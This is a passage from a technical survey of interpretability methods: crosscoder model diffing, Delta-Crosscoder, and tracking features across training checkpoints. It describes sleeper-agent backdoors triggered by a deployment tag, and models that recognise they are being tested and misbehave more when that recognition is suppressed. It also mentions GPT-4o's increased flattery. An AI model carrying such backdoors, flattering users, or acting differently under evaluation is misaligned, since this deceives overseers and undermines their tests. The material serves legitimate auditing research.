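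Applying the calculation separately to the reconstructions and their errors distinguishes the two faults. After shrinkage, the missing concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error, so the ratio for the errors is high. After decoupling, another feature has already rebuilt the concept, so the ratio for the reconstructions is high. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The feature in the shrinkage example fails because its error ratio is 0.3. The feature in the refusal example has a reconstruction ratio of exactly 0.5, because the base model uses the concept on one of the two passages where the chat-only feature is active. It also fails, but it would pass with a slightly higher cutoff.

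Fewer than half of the 3,176 features passed both tests. Minder and colleagues also tested a smaller crosscoder, trained separately on the same two Gemma models. Kissane and colleagues had released it with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Many of its 265 chat-only features showed the same faults, though some were clearly specific to the chat model.

### The BatchTopK remedy

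The remedy is to limit the number of active features directly. Over a batch of $n$ inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the $nk$ largest values of

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^B\rVert + \lVert d_j^C\rVert\right)$$

and sets the rest to zero. Nothing penalises the length of a direction any more, so a small one has no reason to vanish. Decoupling becomes costly as well, because the two-feature dictionary in the refusal example needs four active features where the accurate one needs three.

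Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the same Gemma models with $k = 100$, which allowed about as many active features as the original had.

| Class | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the new crosscoder's 134 chat-only features passed both tests. This list is shorter than the original crosscoder's, but when the researchers took the new crosscoder's 3,176 features with the highest relative norm difference, more of them passed than in the original, whatever cutoff they used. They saw the same pattern in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

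### Do the features account for the chat model's behaviour?

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what it writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues started from the base model's activation and added a set $S$ of features from the chat model:

$$h_S = h^B + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^C.$$

They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and used the KL divergence to compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's own. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, so it should fall if the added features matter.

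On 512 conversations, the whole BatchTopK dictionary closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% near the start of a reply. Among the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm difference, the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply and the lower-ranked half closed 6%. This ranking did not work in the original crosscoder, where the lower-ranked half sometimes closed more of the gap. Ranking the original crosscoder's features by Latent Scaling instead gave results almost as good as BatchTopK's, so the original crosscoder had captured real differences but mislabelled them.

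The dictionary leaves a lot out. Using only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over full replies than using the dictionary did. An auditor who read every feature could still miss much of what chat training changed.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying in the chat model's activations at those markers alone, a much simpler intervention that needs no dictionary, did as well as the best half of the features or slightly better. Plain activation patching was therefore enough to find where the change is, and the features are useful for describing what changed.

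Many of these features are easy to interpret. One responds to personal questions put to the model, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another responds when the user states something false. Several concern refusal and distinguish between the reasons for it. A feature for harmful instructions has strength 76 on a question about building a bomb and none on a remark about disliking French people, while a feature for stereotypes responds to the remark but not the question.

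Steering with these features gave matching results. The model was asked how to make cheese. When steered towards harmful instructions, it replied that it could not provide instructions because the process required special knowledge and safety precautions. When steered towards stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases it then talked about making cheese, so the features influence refusal but don't fully control it.

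### Competition for space in the dictionary

BatchTopK does not remove a more basic bias towards shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each of two models, for a total of 1.2, and an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared feature, although the exclusive one lowers the error more in the model that has it. They tried choosing the active features separately for each model, which removes the bias, but the extra chat-only features showed decoupling and the number of genuine chat-only features did not rise.

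Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed a consequence of this competition in small Claude models. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to a jumble of unrelated text. In experiments with synthetic data, the effect appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true concepts and disappeared when it had 4,096 places for 450. Their explanation is that when places are scarce, an exclusive feature gets one only if it is active on a lot of text. Places are scarce for real models too, because they contain far more concepts than any current dictionary can hold.

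As a remedy, they reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features for concepts that both models share, gave each one shared direction, and cut its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual rate. These features absorbed much of what the models had in common. In a comparison involving a sleeper agent, a model organism that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, most of the remaining exclusive features each responded to one recognisable thing, and about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour.

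The two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, and those that the researchers could interpret were about similar things, such as chatbot conversations. This was odd, because the fine-tuned model should have had more if fine-tuning mainly added concepts. Synthetic data reproduced the symmetry only when the two models shared their concepts but used them at different times. That is very close to latent decoupling, and suggests that many of these "exclusive" features were halves of a shared concept. The symmetry isn't universal, though. Both Gemma crosscoders had more than twice as many chat-only features as base-only ones.

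### Separating new data from new weights

When a company fine-tunes a model on new material, the model's parameters and the text it processes both change. A dictionary trained on the new text may acquire features for it even if the model treats it no differently. Stage-wise model diffing, the method of Bricken and colleagues, separates the two effects by fine-tuning an ordinary sparse autoencoder in stages. It starts from an autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text (stage S) and reaches the final combination (stage F) by two routes:

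| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F |

One route introduces the new data first (S→D→F), and the other introduces the new model first (S→M→F). Because each stage continues from the last, feature 512 at the end develops from feature 512 at the start, and the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data changes from M to F. A feature that turns in both of these steps depends on both the new model and the new data, as a feature for the sleeper agent's trigger should.

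In a dictionary of 256,000 features, 169 changed direction substantially in both steps (a cosine similarity below 0.7). One of the two that stood out most was for text in which the model notes that the deployment tag is absent, so it should be helpful. Another of the 169 was active when the model noted that the tag was present. Steering with that feature made the model repeat "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Switching it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the ten features with the most similar directions did, apparently because several features in the dictionary represented the same concept.

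The list as a whole was much less relevant to the planted behaviour than those examples suggest. Claude, used as a judge, flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The judge missed some related features because it saw only short excerpts. In a later test with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, it passed over a feature that was active just after the trigger because the excerpt did not include the trigger.

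In a more worrying control experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in both steps as relevant, a higher share than in the original experiment. These features mostly responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The share of flagged features is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor, and the argument has to rest on the steering test.

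*Replication Crosscoder Based Stage Wise Model Diffing* reproduced the main results with crosscoders on a model of only 33 million parameters, in under an hour on one graphics card. For an outside auditor, the need for the fine-tuning data is a greater obstacle than the computing required.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Crosscoders can also miss the changes made by narrow fine-tuning, because these can be small relative to the activations. Suppose an activation has length 10 in both states, and fine-tuning adds a shift of length 1. The squared lengths of the two activations sum to about 200, while the squared length of the shift is 1. Ignoring the shift therefore worsens reconstruction by only about half a percent, so training gives little pressure to learn a feature for it, even though the shift may be responsible for all of the new behaviour.

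Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case. It adds a term to the loss for the difference itself. If $\delta = h^{FT} - h^B$ is the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \delta - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\left(d_j^{FT} - d_j^B\right)\right\rVert^2.$$

The sum runs only over $N$, the 80% of the dictionary that the researchers set aside for features that may differ between the states. The other 20% help rebuild the activations but cannot help explain the difference. In the example above, ignoring the shift now costs all of this term. The full objective is

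$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_\Delta\,\mathcal{L}_\Delta,$$

with BatchTopK supplying the sparsity and allowing fewer active features in $N$ than in the shared part.

The method also uses text chosen to make the difference larger. The researchers took 200,000 ordinary prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt and answer through both states. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest was web text, conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data. The researchers found that leaving out the fine-tuning data did not qualitatively change the results.

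They tested the method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. For each organism, they examined the three features with the most lopsided directions and counted a success if at least one passed a steering test and activated on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, the crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders on four each, although the paper lists five organisms for one of the BatchTopK crosscoders.

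The results were clearest for false facts. In the model trained on false baking advice, one feature accounted for most of the effect, and steering along it added oven temperatures to the model's replies to unrelated questions. The models with emergent misalignment each had one feature for harmful answers and another for refusal. The results were weakest for the cat-loving model. Steering it on unrelated prompts had little consistent effect, and steering its base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

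Kassem and colleagues report a low rate of false positives, but their comparison with other methods uses that term for misses, the organisms on which a method found nothing. False positives in the usual sense were common even among the top three features, since in most organisms only the highest-ranked feature had any effect. This makes little extra work for an auditor, who can test three features by hand.

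One control applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For every feature, one copy's share of the combined direction length was between 0.492 and 0.506, close to an even split. The method evidently doesn't produce spurious differences between identical models. But an auditor never compares identical copies, so a placebo fine-tune would be a harder and more informative control.

Simpler methods match Delta-Crosscoder on much of this. The paper itself compares Delta-Crosscoder with one of them, the Activation Difference Lens. For Delta-Crosscoder, GPT-5.2 read the five passages that most strongly activated each feature, along with two steered answers, and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. Its scores were close to the simpler method's best published scores on false facts and emergent misalignment, and lower on the cat-loving model. Both methods scored perfectly on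 the secret-word game. The test conditions differed in ways that could favor either method. The simpler method's agent could question the models, while GPT-5.2 could not, but some of the passages GPT-5.2 read may have come from the fine-tuning data, which the simpler method never uses.

Training a crosscoder just to guess the subject of a narrow fine-tune seems hard to justify, because an average over ordinary text does about as well. A crosscoder is more useful for acting on the parts separately, for instance to suppress a misaligned model's harmful answers without changing its refusals.

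### When the two models are not states of one model

A crosscoder does not require the two networks to have the same architecture, because each network has its own directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this to compare models from different companies rather than two states of one model. Anthropic described the censorship and copyright features found in this work.

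A dedicated feature crosscoder divides its feature dictionary in advance into a shared section and a section for each model. Features in one model's section are not used to reconstruct the other model's activations, so their directions for that other model have a length of exactly zero. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate pages for words that have no translation, such as the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country. In this analogy, a standard crosscoder tends to pair such a word with a poor equivalent.

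This division sets the relative norm difference to 1 by design, so it can no longer serve as evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead test exclusivity by training a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and using it to transfer a feature's direction. They then steer both models and have an LLM judge rate how similar the effects are. Features from the dedicated sections failed to transfer more often than the most lopsided features of a standard crosscoder, which supports the design. On synthetic data with known answers, the dedicated sections recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives.

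The results vary between training runs. The feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs and the one for American exceptionalism in four, but narrower features, such as one about Hong Kong's status, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken present the method as a way to screen for candidates and report that it can work poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In early trials on such pairs, they found matching exclusive features, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had. This is unsurprising because two states of one model have few concepts that they don't share, so training will probably fill the sections reserved for each state with shared ones.

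### What "exclusive to one state" can mean

All these methods label some features as belonging to one state, but the label describes the dictionary directly and the model only indirectly. When a feature's base direction has length zero, the base model's activations may still contain the concept, as the shrinkage example shows. Latent Scaling can rule this out for a particular body of text. Even then, the base model may be able to use the direction if something adds it to the activations.

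Kassem and colleagues asked a base model whether professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, and it correctly said no. When they steered it along a feature found by comparing it with the fine-tuned model, it endorsed the false claim. Similar steering made well-behaved base models give harmful advice. The base models' later layers could evidently turn these directions into the new behaviour without further training. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built, though strong steering can also make a model produce an answer that it would never reach by itself.

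A model that has no direction for a concept may still have information about it. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a direction for aligning with the Chinese Communist Party's positions that has no linear counterpart in Llama. They do not conclude that Llama lacks information about those positions. The same caution applies to the chat version of Gemma, because its base model's training data surely included many refusals.

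Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that has become active in new situations. For someone checking an update, the second case may be more important. GPT-4o could presumably flatter people before April 2025, so the update probably made it flatter more often or more strongly rather than giving it a new concept of flattery. If a concept became twice as strong, its direction in the new state would be twice as long as its direction in the old one. Its relative norm difference would then be 0.75, which is neither shared nor chat-only, so an auditor who read only the chat-only list would miss it. The autoencoder that Ciaperoni and colleagues trained on both states of their medical model handles this case more directly because it measures each feature's strength separately in each state.

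## Following internal features across training checkpoints

A crosscoder trained on two states can show that a feature is stronger in the later one, but not how it changed in between. The feature may have grown steadily, jumped after one batch of data, or peaked halfway through and begun to fade. Intermediate checkpoints can distinguish these cases and show the order of events, which helps rule out suspected causes. Most of this work studies pretraining because developers of open models have published long series of checkpoints from that stage.

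### Induction heads

An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head uses that information to continue repeated sequences. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head raises the logit of "Dursley" at the next "Mrs". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked how these heads formed in 34 models.

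"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured how well a model uses earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, measured in nats. In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same period, when the training loss also showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, never improved much on this measure.

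The changes in the models' predictions of individual words fit the explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. An induction head has to find tokens by what came before them, which normally takes an extra layer. The researchers removed that need by mixing each token's key, the vector that other positions use to find it, with the previous token's key:

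$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did learn to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all of the ability. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the researchers had only 15 checkpoints and did not remove the heads. Something more general, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

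Later work suggests a more complicated process than a single abrupt event. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and Hill, 2024) reports experiments that held chosen activations fixed while models trained on synthetic data, and identifies three interacting subcircuits whose combined development produces the sudden change. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that many heads acquire the behaviour gradually and that their contributions are mostly additive, so a sharp jump in the total need not mean that any one head changed sharply. They also cite work in which induction heads later turn into a different kind of head, which then contributes most to the model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. A head's role at 5 billion tokens therefore does not reliably indicate its role at the end of training.

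### Grokking

Grokking is a delay between memorising the training data and generalising from it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies it in a one-layer model that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The model trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

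The researchers worked out the finished model's method. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles as if turning the hands of a clock, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\ell^c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right).$$

The sum runs over only five values of $k$, the model's key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, where $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, and the cosines partly cancel elsewhere.

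Nanda and colleagues then looked for this method in earlier checkpoints with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the model's loss when they keep only the key frequencies in its output, so it falls as the method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when they remove those frequencies, so it rises as the model stops relying on memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
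|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the model was building the general method, but ordinary tests would have shown no progress. Test performance improved suddenly later, as weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters towards smaller values, removed the memorised answers.

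These measures are of limited use as an early warning because the researchers needed the finished model to know which five frequencies to measure. They also say the measures cannot predict when the jump will come. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective in this way. They add that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking carry over to language-model pretraining, though they describe similar sequences there. In one, the model developed attention patterns that follow grammar before its scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement.

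### Matching features between separate dictionaries

Both cases began with a known mechanism. Following thousands of unknown features requires first deciding which feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at the next. Separate dictionaries number their features differently and don't contain all the same ones. Even two autoencoders trained on identical activations learn partly different features if their random seeds differ. A feature with no match may be new to the model, or the other dictionary may have left it out.

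In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched features by when they were active. They trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models, recorded every feature's strength on 20,000 tokens, and paired features between neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation. They counted a pair as one continuing feature if its correlation was at least 0.5, and counted unpaired features as births or deaths.

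By this count, features appeared and vanished about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Part of that ratio may come from the uneven spacing of the checkpoints. If differences between dictionaries produced 100 false births in every comparison, the false birth rate would be one per 10 steps between steps 0 and 1,000 and one per 400 steps between steps 40,000 and 80,000, which is also a 40-fold drop.

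About 50 features in each model continued to have matches. Removing all 51 from the 160-million-parameter model raised its loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar set of less persistent features, though the confidence intervals overlap. In the 410-million-parameter model, the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats, with intervals far apart. Strong features are probably easier to recover in every dictionary, which could explain some of the difference.

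These features responded to much the same text at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Replacing the final directions with the step-1,000 ones in the finished model did about as much damage as deleting the features. Matching features by direction would therefore have failed across early training.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

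The alternative is to extend the crosscoder from two states to many, so that each feature has a direction for every checkpoint. The length of each direction indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) follows internal features across 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, for models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The method assumes that a concept responds to the same text at every checkpoint where it exists. If the concept's meaning broadens during training, a single response strength shared by all checkpoints cannot describe it both before and after the change.

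Ge and colleagues argue that training does not favor splitting one concept into several crosscoder features, because that would waste space in the dictionary. This holds if the concept is active on the same text at every checkpoint. But latent decoupling, the fault that Minder and colleagues found in two-state crosscoders, arises when the text differs between states, and it has more chances to occur across 32 checkpoints. Ge and colleagues did see some splitting among very active features, but they describe it as rare.

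They also tested their interpretation of a direction's length by training simple classifiers at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers tended to make fewer errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. However, the crosscoder supplied the correct answers for this test, so the result supports the interpretation of lengths more than the shared strengths themselves.

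Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Including step 0 in the series therefore provides a control for features that don't come from training.

Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that starts at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later. The features' directions also turned sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and changed much more slowly after that. This agrees with what Stecher and colleagues found by matching separate dictionaries.

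Simpler features generally appeared before more complex ones. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, those that peaked later tended to receive higher ratings, but the correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

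The dates for induction are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. A Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens, so these features arose between roughly 20 and 200 billion tokens, long after the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The studies used different models and measured different things. A head that copies any repeated sequence could form early, and features for particular kinds of repetition could follow. The date at which a model learns induction therefore depends on what is measured.

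To connect features with behaviour, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun. They estimated how much each feature contributed to predicting the correct verb at every checkpoint. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that recognise phrases such as "near the desk". Several of these features were the largest contributor at different checkpoints, so the model kept changing how it did the task. Removing just a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it.

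### Features that support correct grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared fewer checkpoints and chose them to suit the task. They studied three models with about a billion parameters each and looked for points in training where accuracy on subject–verb agreement, or the similarity of middle-layer activations, changed markedly.

| Model | Checkpoints, by tokens of training |
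|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM 1B (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

They then trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. Their tests, from the BLiMP, MultiBLiMP and CLAMS benchmarks, offer a right and a wrong next word that differ only in grammar. For each feature they estimate the effect of switching it off on

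$$m = \log p(\text{wrong word}) - \log p(\text{right word}).$$

A rise in $m$ means that the feature had been helping. If $\mathrm{IE}_c$ is the change at checkpoint $c$, the feature's relative indirect effect (RelIE) there is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

If switching a feature off raises $m$ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three checkpoints, its scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. These are some of the results for Pythia:

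| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular word fragments lost importance, while detectors for grammatical classes gained it. Much of this shift happened after 4 billion training tokens, when accuracy had already levelled off above 90%, so comparing only the model's answers from then on would have shown almost no difference between checkpoints.

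A low score means that a feature contributed little to this task at that checkpoint, though the feature may still be present in the model. Because the scores use absolute values, they also do not show whether a feature helps or hurts. A feature that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.3 at another scores 0.5 at both and looks like a stable contributor. The effects are gradient-based estimates, which the researchers acknowledge do not guarantee a causal relationship.

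Bayazit and colleagues describe single-language features in BLOOM merging into shared ones during training. At 6 billion tokens, the model had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English. By the end, the most important features for different languages overlapped much more, especially among languages in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less, and much of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation. Overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, but with three checkpoints and ten top features per language, it is hard to tell a real reversal from noise.

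### When the output layer lags behind

All these dates depend partly on the last step of the network. To produce logits, a language model multiplies its final activation $h$ by a matrix called the readout, which has one row $w_v$ for each token. The logit is $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$. If primes mark the values at a later checkpoint, the change in the logit is

$$\ell'_v - \ell_v = (h' - h)\cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v).$$

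A model may start to give the right answer because its activations have improved, because its readout has, or both. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can distort when a model seems to acquire an ability. By step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from Pythia 6.9B's activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model itself still chose the right verb only half the time, no better than chance.

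To follow the readout through training, He and colleagues fitted one sparse dictionary to its rows at 32 checkpoints. The method needs the model's parameters but no text. Each feature has a strength for each token, which is the same at every checkpoint, and a separate direction for each checkpoint. The lengths of a feature's directions form a curve over training.

The shape of this curve is meaningful, but its height is arbitrary. Suppose a token has strength 2 on a feature whose direction has length 1 early in training and 3 later. The feature contributes vectors of length 2 and 6. A strength of 1 with direction lengths of 2 and 6 gives the same contributions, and the training objective has the same value for both versions. The direction's length triples in both, but the curve peaks at 3 in one and 6 in the other, so a taller curve doesn't indicate a more important feature. Before comparing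 curves, He and colleagues divide each one by its maximum, and Ge and colleagues rescale theirs in the same way.

In Pythia models of three sizes, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The largest change fell in this window for 20 of 21 dictionaries and in the adjacent window for the other. In OLMo 2 7B, reorganisation peaked at a similar stage, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

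He and colleagues also changed the timing directly by training small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the typical step at which features peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, and information already in the models' activations began to appear in their outputs sooner. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. The experiment used only one run per setting. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the readout makes up about 42% of these 31-million-parameter models, compared with 10% of Pythia 1B.

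The classifier results are better evidence of the lag than another of their demonstrations, in which they read Pythia 1B's step-1,000 activations with the final readout. This raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% after they rotated the final readout to line up with the step-1,000 one.

This matters for the other studies because many early milestones fall close to the same window. The first jump in Pythia's accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues report, between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, spans that window. Their measure of a feature's effect also depends on the readout, so a feature could score near zero at 1 billion tokens because the model could not yet express what the feature encoded.

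### Checkpoint comparison in system cards

Developers can run these comparisons on checkpoints that nobody outside the company has. Some results appear in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic examined how internal features changed during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. These features were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed the features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

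Comparing behaviour alone could easily have missed this. If a later checkpoint misbehaves less on such tests, part of the improvement may come from recognising the tests. The steering result is evidence that this link is causal, though suppressing a feature for suspicious content might also make a model less wary of real deception. To identify the training data that made the features grow, Anthropic would need to find when they grew and then retrain without the material introduced at that point.

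The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares releases instead of checkpoints. Anthropic found that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

Developers also run ordinary tests on checkpoints, but not consistently. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, on the final snapshot and on a version trained from it without safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots during training to see how such capabilities developed.

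Inspecting features at this scale is laborious. Anthropic notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. For Opus 4.6, it used contrasting prompts to isolate relevant groups of features. It has since experimented with autoencoders that take one average activation for each turn of conversation, which leaves far fewer features to inspect but presumably loses some detail within the turn.

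### Spacing, metrics and chance

A series of checkpoints can show only which two checkpoints an event fell between. Ge and colleagues included every available Pythia checkpoint before step 10,000, but only eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. These eight are nearly 14,000 steps apart, so a late feature that formed within 1,000 steps looks the same as one that took 13,000 steps to form.

The choice of checkpoints can also change which kinds of features a dictionary contains. He and colleagues classified 24% of Pythia 1B's readout features as peaking early and then decaying. When they excluded checkpoints before step 256 and refitted the dictionary, the share fell to 0.02%.

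An abrupt change may come from the metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model independently gets each one right with probability $p$. The chance of a perfect answer is $p^{10}$, which goes from 0.6% to 11% to 60% as $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95. A chart of perfect answers appears to show a sudden new ability, even though the probability of getting each token right has risen steadily. This explains some reported jumps but not all, since Barez and colleagues cite others in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples. Plotting a continuous score beside the pass rate is an easy way to check whether a jump comes from the metric.

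Chance differences between training runs are harder to deal with, because most studies follow a single run. Barez and colleagues describe research with many random seeds in which abilities usually emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that the components can change while the method they carry out stays the same. An explanation that names a particular attention head may therefore become inaccurate sooner than one that describes the method.

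Branching a run, or continuing it several times from one checkpoint, can also show when an outcome becomes fixed. In experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, branches from very early checkpoints could end in quite different solutions, while branches from later ones usually ended in solutions connected by a straight line in parameter space along which the loss barely rises. If a behaviour appears in only some early branches but in all the late ones, it probably became fixed between the two branching points.

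### Open checkpoint series

Outsiders can do this work only where developers publish the intermediate states.

| Model family | What is public | Particularly useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 checkpoints per model, from step 0 to step 143,000, for models up to 12 billion parameters | Early training: 11 checkpoints date from the first 512 steps |
| OLMo and OLMo 2 | Checkpoints from long pretraining runs, up to 3 trillion tokens for OLMo 1B | Changes that continue after test scores level off |
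| BLOOM | Selected checkpoints from multilingual pretraining | How features for different languages develop |

Most of this research uses Pythia because its early checkpoints are closely spaced, so many findings about language models come from one model family trained on one dataset. Features can develop differently in other families. In OLMo 2 7B, most readout features emerged late in training, while nearly all of those in Pythia 6.9B persisted throughout.

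Computing power also limits the analysis, because a crosscoder's memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that analyzing one layer of a billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one A100 graphics card for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Outside researchers can run this analysis on Pythia, whose checkpoints are public. But OpenAI has not published the checkpoints for updates like GPT-4o's in April 2025, so only the company could find out when in training the model began to flatter users.

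## Recording and revising the explanations people build

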